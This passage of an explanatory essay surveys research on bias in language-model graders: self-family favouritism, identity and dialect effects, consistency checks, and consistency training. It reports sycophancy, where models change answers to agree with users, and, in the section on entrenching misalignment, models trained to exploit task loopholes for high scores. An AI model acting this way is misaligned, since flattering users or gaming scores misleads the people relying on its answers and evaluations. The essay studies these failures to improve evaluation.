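Some model graders are about as accurate as the weaker check. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive language models mark 1,000 proofs. Human graders had passed 85.5 percent of the proofs that all three models passed. In *LemmaBench* (2026), which uses research-level mathematics, experts reviewed 44 proofs by language models and accepted 67 to 83 percent of those that a model judge had passed. That review dates from September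 2025, so newer judges probably do better. Grayzel's result also suggests that the three models often make the same mistakes, since three independent 80 percent checks would have done much better. Asking several models is therefore a poor substitute for a single, more careful reading.

### Evidence on model graders

No published test seems to have put different people's names on the same proof and compared the marks. The closest evidence concerns proofs written by language models. According to *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini clearly favoured olympiad solutions by other OpenAI models, compared with human graders' marks. Claude 3.7, from a rival company, also favoured them, by 8.1 percent, while OpenAI's o3-mini gave them 3.7 percent fewer points. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested university-level proofs, controlling for proof quality and judge strictness, and found negligible favouritism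 within a model family. The olympiad result rests on only six problems, so the second finding is probably the better guide.

Peer review offers tests with human authors, although a paper's merit is less definite than a proof's validity. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) showed language models the same papers under 16 institutions and under men's and women's names. The ratings changed systematically with the institution. The effect of gender depended on the model, with Gemini 2.0 tending to favour men and GPT-4o women. In most models, the bias was larger for papers that had been rejected. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites a similar experiment on over 1,000 economics papers, in which models distinguished good papers from bad ones but still gave higher ratings when the stated author was a prominent man or came from an elite institution.

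The effects can be much larger when there is no agreed answer. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports 192,000 ratings of how far four models agreed with short statements on political and social topics. Each model rated each statement under ten conditions, which varied the stated source or gave none. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. For DeepSeek Reasoner, agreement fell by about 6 percent overall and 24 percent on international relations. In one case, its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 percent to zero. It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to hold the Chinese government's view, but that expectation has no bearing on whether the statement is right.

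A grader can also react to an author's writing style. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three versions, one with grammar errors, one in slang and one in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two models, told to disregard style, marked the answers out of 10. One model deducted 1.9 points from essays in slang and 1.35 from essays in non-native phrasing, and the other deducted 1.2 and 0.9. In mathematics and programming, only one of the twelve comparisons showed a significant penalty, of 0.4 points.

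This fits the theory, but the mathematics result is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The questions were easy, such as solving 2x = 8. The models gave nearly everyone close to full marks, and their marks barely correlated with those of human graders, so there was little room for a bias to appear.

Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues (2025), in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, had GPT-4o mark 394 answers written by American pupils, each containing a grammatical feature of African American Vernacular English. They compared each answer's score with that of a copy with that one feature standardised. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average difference was 0.02 points, well within the range expected by chance. Many of the copies still contained other nonstandard grammar, so standardising all of it might have made a larger difference.

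They also told GPT-4o, in a second prompt, not to mark down the dialect. The average mark rose by 0.34 points for the originals and by 0.26 for the standardised copies. The second prompt also had a more lenient rubric, which no longer required a complete explanation for full marks. This change, rather than the instruction about dialect, may account for most of the increase, especially as the copies gained almost as much as the originals.

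A grader can remove a proof's style before marking it, so that style doesn't affect the score. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the MathArena evaluation platform uses a language model to rewrite every proof in a standard format, keeping the mathematics, before other models mark it. Removing proxies in lending discards information about the outcome, but removing style from a proof loses no information about whether it is correct, as long as the rewriting leaves the mathematics unchanged.

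*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models answered objective questions differently when users mentioned facts about themselves, such as their religion or age. The paper's system deletes such facts unless the correct answer depends on them, which reduced the variation between identities by 77 percent on average. Instructing the models to disregard the user's identity was much less reliable, and it increased the variation on a test of refusing dangerous requests.

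There is also some evidence that more capable models are less affected. In *DIF*, Yin and Huang (2025) gave eight models 1,000 school mathematics problems and told each model to adopt an identity, such as an Asian American assistant. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, solved 302 problems with no assigned identity and 165 when told to be physically disabled. A 70-billion-parameter model solved 597 with no assigned identity and between 584 and 599 under every identity. Solving problems in character isn't the same as marking someone else's work, but the pattern is what we would expect from the calculation for imperfect graders.

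### Checking for errors without an answer key

If the correct answer doesn't depend on the author, anyone can find errors by changing the author and comparing the marks, without knowing which mark is right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave this idea a general form. A consistency check has two parts, a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers, such that

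P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(y₁, y₂, …)

where the y's are the true answers. If a model's inputs satisfy P and its outputs violate Q, at least one output must be wrong. For grading, P is "the same proof under two names" and Q is "the same mark".

The method was developed for tasks where people can't judge the answers themselves, such as evaluating chess positions. Leela, a chess program stronger than any human, rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating. But in 20 percent of such positions, it changed Leela's rating by more than 0.05, and in about 1 in 1,100, by more than 0.5. Eight times as much search, which makes Leela play better, made inconsistencies 3 to 6.6 times rarer but did not eliminate them.

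The check works only if P implies Q. For a lender, P would be "two applicants from different groups have the same file" and Q would be "they have the same risk". In the four-row table, the risks differ by 10 points, so a model that gives the two groups different forecasts hasn't necessarily made a mistake. A regulator may still forbid different forecasts, but for reasons other than accuracy.

A failed check also doesn't reveal what caused the error. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9 percent of a model's answers changed. When they only paraphrased a sentence, 14.1 percent changed, and the difference could easily be chance. An auditor looking for gender bias therefore needs to compare the swap with a harmless edit. Someone checking only whether the model is reliable can use the paraphrases alone. A paraphrase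 doesn't change the correct answer, so whenever the model's answer changes, at least one of its two answers is wrong. Its average error rate across the two versions is therefore at least 7 percent.

### Training a model to be consistent

A developer can also train a model to give the same answer when an irrelevant cue changes. Most of this work concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. *Position* (2026) describes sycophancy as a failure of invariance, in which the answer changes when only the user's preference has changed.

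*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests two methods. Both use a pair of prompts, one clean and one with a cue, such as a user saying that they like answer A. The first method trains the model to answer the prompt with the cue as it answered the clean one. The second trains the model's internal state, so that it processes the part shared by both prompts in the same way. Neither method needs an answer key. The table shows how often three models avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user, and how accurate they were with no suggestion.

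| Model | Avoids wrong suggestion: before | Trained on answers | Trained on internal state | Accuracy: before | Trained on answers | Trained on internal state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

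The same method could train a grader to give a signed proof the same mark it gave the anonymous version. Yin and Huang similarly suggest penalising a model during training when an irrelevant identity changes its answer.

A later comparison shows that the models learn to follow hints less often, without learning to tell right hints from wrong ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four such methods. They tested the models on questions that the models got wrong without help, adding a hint that pointed either to the right answer or to another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less, and the drop was about the same for each.

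That is mostly desirable for an author's name, because a name is never evidence about a proof that the grader has fully understood. A fallible grader does lose a little information, as in the calculation above. The other, more worrying finding concerns the position of the hint, which always came before the question during training. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. A grader trained with names at the top of the page might therefore still be influenced by a signature at the bottom.

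### A consistent grader can still be wrong

A grader that passes every proof is perfectly consistent, because no change of name, dialect or handwriting affects its marks. But in the example with two equal groups, it is wrong about half the proofs. A developer who measured only consistency would prefer it to a careful grader that is occasionally inconsistent. This risk is realistic because model judges tend to be too generous. The MathArena team found this often enough that it uses the lowest mark when its three judges nearly agree.

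Consistency training has the same limit. It copies the answer to the clean prompt, so it helps only if that answer is good. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could make a model consistently unsafe, and in their safety experiments they used only prompts that the model already handled well.

Africa and Mani (2026) write in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that "consistency is not the same as correctness". They trained 108 models to misbehave in particular ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. This usually reduced some faults, such as exploiting loopholes in a task to get a high score, but it usually made sycophantic models even more likely to confirm users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. They suggest that consistency training weakens faults that come and go with the wording of a prompt and strengthens those that are stable.

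Testing a grader properly therefore requires swapping the names on proofs to see whether it reacts to the author, and using proofs with planted errors, like those of Ospanov and colleagues, to see whether it can tell a valid proof from an invalid one.

### Essays, diagnoses and hiring on merit

If an essay rubric concerns only the text, identical essays deserve identical marks, so a swap test is as meaningful as it is for a proof. But the rubric determines the right mark only roughly, so that mark is much less clear than it is for a proof. *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024) used about 25,000 essays by American pupils, on which pairs of human markers had an agreement score of 0.745, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

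Among pupils with the same human mark, a language model trained to reproduce those marks scored girls slightly higher than boys (by 0.06 standard deviations) and Black pupils slightly lower than White pupils (by 0.07). The data can't show whether the model added a bias or partly corrected one in the human marks. In a disputed proof, by contrast, an expert could point to the step that fails.

Holding the essay fixed avoids this problem. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, describes an early experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different marks depending on the pupil's stated race and social class. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* (2026) reports a newer experiment with writing by 652 teenagers. Adding demographic details raised the models' marks by about 2 points out of 100. Adding a rubric lowered them by 3, and adding both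 made no significant difference. Even with both, the demographic details could have changed individual essays' marks without changing the average much.

If an essay rubric rewards standard grammar, pupils who grew up speaking another dialect will tend to lose marks even when the grader applies the rubric correctly. Whether the essay should test grammar at all is a harder question, and the answer depends on what schools are for.

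In diagnosis, the correct answer is a fact about the patient's body, but the doctor sees only part of the evidence, so the calculation for proofs applies directly. Suppose a disease is present in 60 percent of one group of patients and 40 percent of another. A positive result on an 80 percent accurate test then means an 86 percent chance of disease in the first group and 73 percent in the second. Doctors normally use group disease rates in this way, and ignoring them would make their estimates worse. Like the grader, though, a doctor can often get better evidence, in this case by ordering a better test, and the group then matters much less. Even after perfect testing, sex can remain relevant if it affects which treatment works.

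Hiring on merit is closer to lending. The right answer depends on how well each candidate would do the job, which a résumé doesn't fully show, so a candidate's group may still help predict it. An employer can make part of the decision more like grading a proof by giving every candidate the same piece of work, such as a program to write, and marking the results without names. The correct mark then doesn't depend on who did the work. A may still improve a prediction of next year's performance from those marks.
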